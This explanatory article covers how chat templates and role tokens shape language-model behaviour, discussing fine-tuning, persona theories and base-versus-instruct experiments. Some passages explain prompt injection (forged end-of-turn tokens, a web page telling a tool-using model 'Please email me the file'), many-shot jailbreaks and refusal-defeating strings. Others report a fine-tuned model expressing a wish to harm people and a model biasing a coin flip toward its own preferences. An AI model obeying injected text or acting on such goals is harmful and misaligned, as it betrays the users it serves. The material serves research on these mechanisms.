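# How chat templates and role tokens tell a language model what situation it is in

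## What a chat template is and what the model sees

A chat template is a fixed rule that converts a list of messages into the sequence of tokens a chat model takes as input. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, such as whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A person using a chat service sees only messages from two parties in turn. A programmer building on the service sends a list of messages, each with some content and a role, such as user or assistant. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, a few of which mark who is speaking and whose turn comes next.

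OpenAI introduced an early format of this kind, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in March 2023, when it gave outside programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT. Earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while the new ones took messages with metadata. OpenAI noted in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that the system still rendered these messages as tokens, using ChatML. In a technical note on ChatML, OpenAI wrote that the markup makes the source of each piece of text explicit, particularly the boundary between human and AI text.

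### One conversation under two templates

A short conversation might be stored as a list of two messages, each with a role and a content field. The first message has the role "system", which usually holds a developer's instructions, and the content "You are a helpful assistant". The second has the role "user" and the content "What is the capital of France?" The table shows this conversation as a token sequence, read from top to bottom, under the templates of two open model families. The Llama column follows Meta's prompt format guide, *Llama 3.1*. The Qwen column uses the ChatML template, as described in *Key Concepts* by Alibaba's Qwen team.

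| Part | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin-of-text token | one special token | none |
| Opening system tag | header-start token, the word "system", header-end token, blank line | turn-start token, the word "system", line break |
| Content | You are a helpful assistant | You are a helpful assistant |
| End of turn | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token, line break |
| Opening user tag | header-start token, the word "user", header-end token, blank line | turn-start token, the word "user", line break |
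| Content | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
| End of turn | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token, line break |
| Assistant header | header-start token, the word "assistant", header-end token, blank line | turn-start token, the word "assistant", line break |

The start and end markers in the table are special tokens, vocabulary entries that the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) reserves for structure. Ordinary text does not normally produce them. This matters for security because a user who could type a working end-of-turn token could forge a message from the next speaker. In its note on ChatML, OpenAI warned of this risk when developers assemble the format as a raw string, and compared it to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form is run as a database command.

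A role tag is the full sequence of template tokens that opens or closes a message and names its role. In both templates, the role name is an ordinary word that becomes a label only when it appears next to a special token.

The assistant header is an opening tag with no message after it, which prompts the model to reply. Without the header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to the software library through which many people run open models. With the header in place, a Llama model writes its answer and then generates the end-of-turn token, as Meta's *Llama 3* describes, and the software stops there. The tokens between the end of the user's message and the first token of the answer (the last two rows of the table) make up the template region, which is five tokens long in either family.

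Other templates mark speakers differently. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts markers around each user message and gives the reply no opening marker of its own. Zephyr-7B, which a different team tuned from the same Mistral base model, has one marker for each speaker. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) compares templates and shows that DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:".

Models that reason at length or call tools need more labels. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have five roles, adding "developer" and "tool" to the usual three, and they divide the assistant's output into channels, one for reasoning and another for the final answer. OpenAI warns developers not to show the reasoning channel to users, because it did not train that channel to the same safety standards as the final answer. Model families also label tool results differently, with Llama 3.1 giving them their own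 role and Qwen3 wrapping them in a user message.

### How a role tag gets its effect

A special token has no built-in meaning. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code, shapes the embeddings of the tokens that occur in that text. A chat token that never occurs there keeps roughly the random numbers it started with. Using an untrained chat token can be worse than using none. In an experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), prompts in the chat format made Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, produce gibberish.

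Meaning comes from instruction fine-tuning. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further on many conversations, all in one template. The result is an instruct model. The training objective is the same as before, next-token prediction, with one change that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as prompt masking: the loss, the number that training drives down, leaves out the prompt. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the formatted conversation and A is the set of positions that belong to the assistant's answers, then

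L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t in A.

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that appears in the example answer. In multi-turn conversations, some developers include every assistant turn in A, while others include only the last.

Raschka, who writes tutorials on training language models, stresses that masking removes the prompt from the target but leaves it in the input. So the model gets practice in using the user's messages and the tags around them, but not in writing them. Every prediction of an answer token depends on the preceding tags, and each training step adjusts the model's weights (including the tags' embeddings in full fine-tuning) to improve these predictions. After thousands of examples in which a helpful answer follows the assistant header, the header makes a helpful answer likely. The set A usually includes the end-of-turn token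 as well, which is how the model learns to stop.

Lambert proposes an exercise that shows the change. The student fine-tunes OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, on conversations and prints its output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed role markers. A few hundred steps later it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

A template's meaning therefore does not carry over from one trained model to another, even when both come from the same base. *Gemma* (2024) states that Google's instruct models can still produce coherent text without their format, but that such input lies outside what the models saw in training and very likely makes the output worse.

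### Why base models respond to chat labels

Plain labels, by contrast, appear throughout a base model's training text, in forum threads and other conversations where a name marks each contribution. Predicting such text well means predicting what that kind of speaker would write next. Lambert points out that without any labels, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if the text were a list of quiz questions. Labels make an answer more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes turning a base model into a rudimentary assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant", perhaps with some sample conversations in front, and letting the model complete the Assistant's turn. Askell and colleagues used fourteen sample conversations in 2021. The model is still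 only predicting text, but the prompt has narrowed down what sort of text it is.

For a long time, chat-specific special tokens were absent from pre-training, which gave a convenient way to separate base models from chat models. Qwen's guide still defines its base models as ones that "do not know the predefined chat template". But on the download page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, released in February 2026, Qwen says that it did train the control tokens, because many users adapt a model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. If the chat tokens were untrained, those users would have to train the embeddings too, and this model's embedding table has 248,320 entries of 4,096 numbers each, or about a billion numbers. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Japanese model whose developers went further. They used a dedicated separator token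 throughout varied pre-training data, including question-answering, and reported that the model had some chat ability before post-training began.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar experiment, after which the open model's developers decided against the approach. They put instruction data in different formats into mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on selected data. When the data contained chat special tokens, the model emitted those tokens in its answers to test questions, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When they kept the template but wrote its markers in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. Most of the drop to zero occurred because the scoring program could no longer find the answers among the stray markers, so it doesn't show that the model got worse at arithmetic. The comparison still separates the effect of new vocabulary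 entries from the effect of a chat-like layout, which did little harm.

The final Olmo 3 recipe kept the instruction data but replaced the template and special tokens with line breaks. Its base model was therefore trained on a good deal of assistant-style text but no chat tokens, whereas Qwen3.5's base model was trained with chat tokens. Anyone who uses a recent base model as a stand-in for "no chat training" has to check whether its training data included chat tokens or only assistant-style text without them.

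### Format and inserted words

A chat template can add message boundaries, role names, and text inside a message, such as a default system message. Strictly speaking, only the boundaries and role names are format, while the text is content. A default system message can change a model's behaviour simply because the model follows the instructions in it.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduces prompts for two models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In those prompts, LLaDA-8B's template only wraps the user's message, while Dream-7B's also inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant." Applying "the chat template" is therefore a different intervention for each model. Meta's rendering of the France example includes two lines that the table above leaves out, a knowledge-cutoff date and the current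 date. The recommended system message for gpt-oss includes "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", along with dates and a line that sets the reasoning effort. If an experimenter removes all of this and the model describes itself differently, the result shows little about the effect of format, because the removed text also described the model. Qwen stopped inserting a default system message with Qwen3, so the effect of format is easier to study in its newer models.

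Test software, too, can make several changes at once. In lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for running standard tests on language models, the tester can turn on the chat template. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the same option removes the space that normally precedes an answer and, by default, presents worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. Two scores from the same model on the same questions may therefore differ for reasons other than role tags.

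Role names are part of the format, but in most templates they are also English words that appear often in pre-training text, so "assistant" may keep some of the associations it had there. The names vary between developers. Gemma's template labels the model's turn "model", Llama 3.1's tool role is called "ipython", and PLaMo 2 has a role named "input".

### Looking inside the model

Some experiments examine a model's computation, not only what it writes, and describing them requires a few terms. An activation is a number, or more often a list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a particular token. Activations vary with the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

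Most chat models are transformers, which process every token position through a stack of layers. Each position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it. The model predicts the next token from the list's final state.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes a weight for every earlier token, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In a model that writes from left to right, attention uses no information from later tokens. The tokens of the template region come after the user message, so they can receive information from all of it but cannot affect how the model processes it.

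A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For an activation h it computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned and σ converts the result into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the intended one.

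In steering, the experimenter changes the model's activations while it generates text. They pick a direction v, for instance the average difference between activations on two kinds of text, and replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted directions for many character types and found one main axis that tracks how much a model is in its default assistant mode. Models identified as other entities more readily when steered away from that mode. Strong enough steering can distort the output in ways that have little to do with the property being studied.

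Activation patching is more local. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that activation carries something the output depends on.

Safety tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial requests that a model complies with. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and how they judged compliance, so rates from different tests are rarely directly comparable.

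Suppose an instruct model refuses a harmful request inside its chat template but complies when the same request arrives as plain text. The template tokens may have triggered a learned habit of refusing, or they may have updated the model's internal representation of who is speaking and what kind of interaction this is, which then led it to refuse.

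## Two accounts of what the format does, and the tests that separate them

Each explanation of that refusal has a precise form. Let x be the text of the request, t the role tags around it and y the model's answer. On the direct-trigger account, training attaches ways of responding to particular tags, so the probability of an answer depends on the request and the tag:

p(y | x, t)

The model refuses because refusals followed this header in training. Its activations hold no estimate of the situation in between.

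On the represented-situation account they do hold one. Call the hidden variable z: who is speaking and what kind of exchange this is. The tag is evidence about z, and so are the style of the text, s, and its position in the sequence, k. Behaviour then depends on z:

p(y | x, t, k) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | t, s, k), summed over the possible values of z.

Since t appears only in the last factor, a tag can change the answer only by changing the estimate of z.

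The idea that language models infer something hidden about their input is older than ChatML. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, works by inferring a concept that the examples share. The paper showed that this happens when the pre-training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple statistical processes whose visible output depends on unseen states. Real text is much messier, and the result doesn't cover special tokens.

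Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make a similar distinction in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Prompt injection is an attack that hides commands in material such as a web page. A model might resist the attack because it identifies the page as tool output, and therefore as data. Or it might have memorised what common attacks look like, in which case Ye and colleagues expect the model to fail on new ones.

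### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model with access to tools fetches a web page, and the template places the page inside a tool tag. One sentence on the page reads like a user's request: "Please email me the file." Before any evidence, "user" and "tool" are equally likely sources. The tool tag favours "tool" by 4 to 1, meaning that it is four times as likely to appear around tool output as around a user's words. The user-like wording favours "user" by 20 to 1. If tag and wording are independent once the source is known, Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios:

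odds of user to tool = 1 × 1/4 × 20 = 5

Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 5/6, so the model should mostly treat the sentence as the user's, in spite of the tag. (A real tag deserves far more weight than 4 to 1, because the developer's software writes it and the author of a web page can't. The low figure describes a model that relies too much on wording.)

Now suppose the model carries out a command 90% of the time if the user gave it, and never if it came from a tool. The represented-situation account then gives these rates:

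| Tag | Wording | Probability of "user" | Commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool | neutral | 1/5 | 18% |
| none | neutral | 1/2 | 45% |
| tool | user-like | 5/6 | 75% |
| none | user-like | 20/21 | 86% |

Removing the tag makes a large difference when the wording is neutral and a small one when the wording already makes one value of z nearly certain. This assumes that a missing tag isn't evidence, which may be false for an instruct model. Fine-tuning rarely includes untagged text, so the absence of tags could be evidence for another value of z, such as "this is not a conversation".

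Under the direct-trigger account, by contrast, training attached "ignore commands" to the tool tag, so the rate should be near zero in both rows with that tag, whatever the wording. Removing the tag should remove the habit, leaving the model to do whatever it learned to do with untagged text, which might be to continue the web page. This account gives no reason to expect other cues to produce the habit when the tag is missing.

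However, the wording is part of x, so p(y | x, t) can reproduce every row of the table, including the 75%. Any behaviour that fits the represented-situation formula also fits the direct-trigger one. The represented-situation account is the stronger claim and needs support from patterns across many cases or from measurements inside the model.

### Five tests

If a tag works only through z, then anything else that moves z by the same amount should have the same effect. A substitution test replaces the tool tag with another cue that means the same thing, such as a plain sentence stating that the next paragraph came from a web page. The sentence would not trigger a habit tied to the tag's own tokens, though it might if fine-tuning contained many such sentences. The best substitutes are therefore cues that were rarely used for this purpose in the model's training.

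A conflict test sets cues against each other and varies their strength. In logarithms, the odds in the example become a sum, log(1/4) for the tool tag plus log 20 for the wording, which equals log 5. The tag subtracts the same amount whatever the wording. Behaviour should change gradually as the wording becomes more user-like, and a stronger tag should take stronger wording to outweigh it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the effect of examples in a prompt with the same kind of sum, and treats steering as a shift that doesn't depend on the input. In the example, steering worth 4 to 1 towards "user" would cancel the tool tag for any wording. A smooth trade-off is weak evidence on its own, because a classifier that adds a score for the tag to a score for the wording produces the same curve without representing a speaker.

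The breadth test compares many behaviours at once. Suppose the model addresses the writer of a passage as "you" 80% of the time if the writer is the user and 10% of the time if the passage came from a tool. A command rate of 75% implies a probability of 5/6 for "user", which predicts that the model will say "you" 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 10%, or about 68%, of the time. Separate habits need not match this prediction. But habits that fine-tuning taught under the same header could change together anyway, so the informative behaviours are those that training never paired with that header.

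Mediation is the most direct test. The experimenter finds the activations that seem to hold z, fixes them at one value and then changes the tag. If the represented-situation formula is right, the answer should no longer change. If part of the tag's effect survives, that part takes another route through the network. Changing those activations while keeping the tag constant should also reproduce the tag's effect. The choice of activations matters because copying the entire final state at the last position from one run to another will always carry the next-token prediction with it, whichever account is true.

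Finally, in a novelty test, the prompt explains a new format, for example that text between two rows of percent signs comes from a web page. No training example has linked percent signs to a way of responding, so they can't trigger one directly. On the represented-situation account, the model can still use the explanation to treat the percent signs as evidence that the text comes from a web page. A model could also pass by following the explanation as an ordinary instruction, so the experimenter should check behaviours that the explanation doesn't mention.

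### Results that fit both accounts, and a mode in between

The most common finding in this field, that a model behaves differently without its template, fits both accounts equally well, because removing the tags removes both a trigger and evidence. A probe that can read the role from activations, like the role probes of Ye and colleagues, doesn't decide the matter alone either, since any model that responds to tags must carry information about them somewhere. If a tag has no effect, the result can be explained by a missing habit under one account and by stronger evidence from elsewhere under the other. A researcher who chooses z after seeing the result can explain almost anything, so it is better to write down the predicted pattern first.

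Even an effect that looks like a switch can fit both accounts. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a written reasoning phase. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that when the model's output began with "Okay", its accuracy and its use of "wait" closely matched those of the reasoning mode. Later tokens gave "Okay" the most attention, even when it followed the tag that closes the reasoning phase. This fits the direct-trigger account, in which one word can set off a whole way of answering. But this model also typically starts its reasoning with "Okay", so the word is reasonable evidence that reasoning has begun.

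On an intermediate view, the template may set a broad internal mode that many behaviours depend on but that doesn't represent the situation. Night mode on a phone is similar, since one button changes the colours, brightness and notifications at any time of day. Such a mode would pass the breadth and mediation tests but should fail the substitution and novelty tests, because only particular tokens set it. *As a Language Model* (2026) comes close to this view when it describes the chat template as a switch between two ways models talk about themselves, implemented by a direction in the activations. The main axis that tracks a model's default assistant mode could also be either a mode of this kind or a representation of the situation.

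*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) offers a condition for such a state to have content. A state in a network counts as a representation, in the paper's sense, only if the rest of the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't qualify because no tree uses them to represent anything. In a chat model, a state standing for "a tool returned this" should respond to the various signs of tool output and have the various effects appropriate to it.

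### When the word "belief" is justified

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this kind of requirement into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the pattern carries the information. To test whether the system uses it, the experimenter alters the activations so that probes can no longer read the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings as before. If the system does use the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way.

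The last condition matters because an intervention can hurt performance without erasing the intended information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Erasing its information about singular and plural should bring each word to about 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, its performance might also suffer, but the experimenter would have disturbed something other than number.

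The test for misrepresentation is to take a case where the model fails, set the activations to the correct value and see whether the output improves. This gives a definite meaning to the claim that a model "mistook" a web page for its user. If the claim is true, setting the speaker variable to "tool" should stop the model from obeying the page without affecting its fluency or its grasp of the topic. Harding also allows that when two properties go together throughout the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. The tag and the speaker go together in nearly every training conversation, so inputs that separate them are especially valuable.

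Philosophers disagree about parts of Harding's account. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to defining representation relative to a task, because that makes claims about representation less general. It also drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all of Harding's criteria to a small network that judges whether items are the same. It argues that when the network gives a wrong label, it is natural to say that part of it misrepresents two inputs as the same. The objection about tasks has practical consequences for studying chat templates. A "speaker" variable found while studying refusals may play no part when the same model writes code, and only a breadth test would reveal that.

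Belief requires more than representation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give four criteria for calling internal states that mark sentences as true or false belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree. Their earlier work had shown that accuracy alone is a poor guide. Probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

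Their criteria apply fairly easily to a sentence such as "the user wrote this". The state should be right in ordinary conversations. It should not give a high probability to both "the user wrote this" and "only a tool wrote this", and rewording the same information should make little difference. The same way of reading the state should work for both medical questions and code, and the model should act on the state. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief also requires sensible updating as new information arrives, which matters here because the represented-situation account is largely a claim about updating. A result that passes the mediation test supports calling the state a representation. Calling it a belief would also require evidence of coherence and uniformity, and few experiments on chat templates test for either.

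### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, is the fullest statement of a view close to the represented-situation account. They credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. Their account starts from the claim that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. These include many possible versions of the character labelled "Assistant", who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training provides evidence about which version is right. When developers train on an answer, the versions likely to give that answer gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution over versions, so the prompt can shift it further. According to Marks and colleagues, many-shot jailbreaks work because a prompt full of examples in which the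 Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

In this model z is mostly the Assistant's character, and the dialogue format matters because it makes the Assistant's words the text to predict. Much of the support comes from fine-tuning experiments. Models trained to write insecure code later produced text expressing a wish to harm people, but this broad change did not appear when the user messages in the training examples asked for insecure code. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the 19th century. A changed estimate of who is speaking might produce such broad effects, whereas learning a narrow habit would not. However, none of these experiments altered a chat template, so they support the general mechanism but do not establish whether role tags act through it.

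Later work fits the claim that the personas come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early versions of base models and found that these directions still steered the finished instruct models. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derived a test from the same claim. If the persona selection model is right, researchers should be able to understand much of an instruct model's behaviour, or all of it in the strongest version of the account, by examining its base model.

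Marks and colleagues also report that what instruct models write outside the chat format usually looks very similar to a base model's output. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as part of a file for a programming notebook instead of writing a poem. Both accounts predict this, one because the trigger is missing and the other because nothing in the input suggests an assistant.

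Their exceptions are more informative. In one experiment, the prompt was a human turn proposing a coin flip. Heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The prompt stopped just before the result, so the model had to complete the human's words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The effect held across 50 variants, while the base model was usually close to even. Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject when given the start of instructions for making anthrax, outside any dialogue.

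These results are hard to explain by a trigger that depends on the assistant header, because there was no such header. They are also hard to explain by a simple represented-situation account, because a model that represents the human as the speaker would not be expected to bias the coin towards the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one explanation, in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes.

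Conversely, a model can fail to answer as the Assistant even when the chat formatting is in place. When a user's entire message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently continuing a script that calls Anthropic's service. In such a script, those characters would mark where a user's message goes. The content seems to have influenced the reply more than the format did, as the represented-situation account allows. However, this is a single example, and Anthropic's standard "Human" and "Assistant" labels can also occur inside a program.

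The authors don't claim that their model explains everything an AI assistant does, and they set out a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to its characters. At the other, it has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. A "router" falls between these. It is a simple mechanism from post-training that selects which persona to simulate. A router could combine the two accounts of the chat template. A tag would trigger the choice of persona directly, and the persona would then shape everything that follows.

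Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training creates some features that the base model lacks, including ones tied to refusals and to particular template tokens. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the features. The researchers can't yet say whether the new features extend the Assistant persona or reflect something learned from scratch, and they warn that inherited features may simply be easier to interpret. Another weakness is that they can explain away evidence against their theory. When a nonsense string defeats a model's refusals, for example, they attribute the failure to a fault in the simulation, so it doesn't count against the theory.

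Marks and colleagues are least sure whether the persona selection model will remain a good guide to behaviour. Personas come from pre-training, and longer post-training could make behaviour depend on them less. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expected post-training to keep growing.

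## The same prompt with and without the template, in base and instruct models

The most direct way to measure what a chat template does is to give an instruct model the same prompt twice, once inside the template and once as plain text. Repeating the test on the matching base model, for four conditions in total, separates the effect of the template from the effect of post-training.

*As a Language Model*, a September 2026 paper by the independent researcher Jędrzej Maczan, uses three of the four combinations to study how models talk about themselves, leaving out base weights with the template. It covers eight pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Maczan wrote ten prompts of each of four kinds. Self-reference prompts are about the model itself, such as what is happening computationally as it answers. Novelty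 prompts set an unusual scene, such as aliens who want to know what the model is. Unconstrained prompts let the model write anything, and control prompts cover textbook knowledge, such as how a combustion engine works. Ten answers to each prompt in each combination gave 9,600 generations across the eight pairs.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged every answer. It counted a disclaimer when the model denied having inner experience or abilities, or described them as limited ("I'm just a language model"). It counted a claim of experience when the model wrote as a self that feels ("I feel", "I wonder"). Maczan labelled 87 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on every disclaimer. The table gives the averages for self-reference prompts.

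| Measure | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers claiming experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Switching from base to instruct weights raised the disclaimer rate by 24 points when both used plain text, and adding the template raised it by another 17. The switch to instruct weights also made claims of experience more common, whereas the template nearly eliminated them. The template's effect had the same direction in all eight models.

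An instruct model without its template claimed experience almost three times as often as the base model did, so removing the template does not simply return it partway to the base model. Its activations, however, were intermediate. Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations in each condition and drew a line from the base model to the instruct model with its template. The instruct model without the template fell between them in every pair, on average 38% of the way from the base model. These averages reflect every difference between the conditions, including length and style, so they reveal little about self-description in particular.

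Disclaimers appeared in more than a third of the answers without the template and just over half of those with it, so Maczan's description of the template as a switch is too strong. The clearest jump was on unconstrained prompts, where the strength of self-reference was 0.04 in base models, 0.09 in instruct models without the template and 0.63 with it. On control prompts it stayed near zero in all three conditions, so the template does not make a model talk about itself in response to every question.

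Both accounts explain this pattern. Fine-tuning may have trained the model to give disclaimers after the assistant header whenever a user asks about feelings. Or the header may be evidence that an AI system is answering, and AI systems in the training text give such disclaimers. The claims of experience are harder to interpret. Without its template, Gemma 2 9B answered a question about what it feels like to be itself with a line about "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me". That could be the Assistant speaking more freely, or fiction with an invented narrator. The judge scored only what the text claimed, so its scores don't show which reading is right.

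Some of the template's effect may also come from the words it inserts. Three of the eight models are from the Qwen 2.5 series, whose template adds a default system message telling the model it is an assistant.

### Adding the disclaimers back by steering

Maczan then looked for a direction in the activations that controls disclaimers, using the three largest instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The direction is the average middle-layer activation in text with disclaimers minus the average in text without them. Maczan added this direction, at twice its length, to the activations at every generated token. The table shows the share of answers with a disclaimer.

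| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

In all three models, adding the direction without the template produced disclaimers at least as often as using the template did. Maczan concludes that the template acts inside the model like a fixed vector added to its activations.

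The result doesn't establish that. The direction came from comparing disclaiming with not disclaiming, with the template on throughout, rather than from comparing the template with plain text. Adding that direction should produce disclaimers regardless of how the template normally produces them. The experiment shows that the direction is enough to cause disclaimers, but the template may or may not use it.

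There is also some evidence that the disclaimer direction accounts for at most part of what the template does. The template changes disclaimers and claims of experience in opposite directions, so a vector that reproduced its effect would have to do the same. When Maczan subtracted the disclaimer direction, disclaimers fell but claims of experience mostly didn't change. A separate direction for claims of experience also wasn't the reverse of the disclaimer direction. Their cosine was between 0.17 and 0.44, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

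The paper doesn't include a mediation test, which would hold activations along the disclaimer direction constant to test more directly whether the template acts through that direction. It also omits the simpler check of comparing the direction with the average difference between activations with the template and activations with plain text.

A random direction of the same length, used as a control, had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, compared with 10 points from subtracting the disclaimer direction. Maczan has no confirmed explanation and lists this as a limitation. A fall in Qwen's disclaimer rate is therefore weak evidence that a direction is related to disclaimers, although the 30-point rise from adding the disclaimer direction is stronger evidence. The usable range of steering strengths was also narrow. At half the chosen strength,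 the disclaimer rate barely changed (from 54% to 55% across the three models), and at one and a half times the chosen strength, 15% of the outputs were incoherent.

### What base models already contain

The missing condition, base models with the template, would show whether the template needs post-training to have an effect. If they also disclaimed more inside the template, part of the effect would come from pre-training.

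Some evidence suggests that base models refuse harmful requests when prompted in a dialogue format. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models in this format and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the matching chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. Chat training therefore strengthened an existing tendency to refuse harmful requests.

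The base models needed different formats. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small base model, worked with Qwen's chat template unchanged. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense inside Gemma's template, so Kissane and colleagues replaced the role name "model" with "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 7B, they used only the plain labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". They didn't test the base models without any dialogue markers, so we can't tell how much the format contributed to the 48%.

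In Qwen and Gemma, the base model's refusals seem to work the same way as the chat model's. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing that direction from the base models almost eliminated their refusals, and directions taken from the chat models worked in the base models too.

LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Its developers collected their web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the model can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but curtly. Steering it often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help, and removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. The newer models may therefore have learned their polished style of refusal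 from transcripts of earlier chatbots. But the comparison includes only one older model, which is also less capable, so the date of the training data is not the only possible explanation. Readers of the article pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pre-training data, and that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models.

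Another test in the discussion below the article used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection from 2020. With plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests. The tester then added an opening description of a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. With this description, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many refusals were of the incompetent kind. Pythia had no chat training that could have tied refusals to a header, so the description probably worked by changing what sort of text the model was predicting. This fits the represented-situation account for a base model reading ordinary words, but an instruct model reading special tokens could work differently.

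*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) examines the character behind such answers. The researchers asked three instruct models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, with 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. The first direction had characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The characters' positions along it were similar in every pair of models (correlations above 0.92), and the models' default Assistant was almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other characters. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the first one found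 by the analysis.

To see how much of this came from pre-training, Lu and colleagues first fed the instruct model's answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly identical directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any good language model would represent a ghost's lines differently from a consultant's. They got stronger evidence from steering, in which they added the axis from instruct models to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

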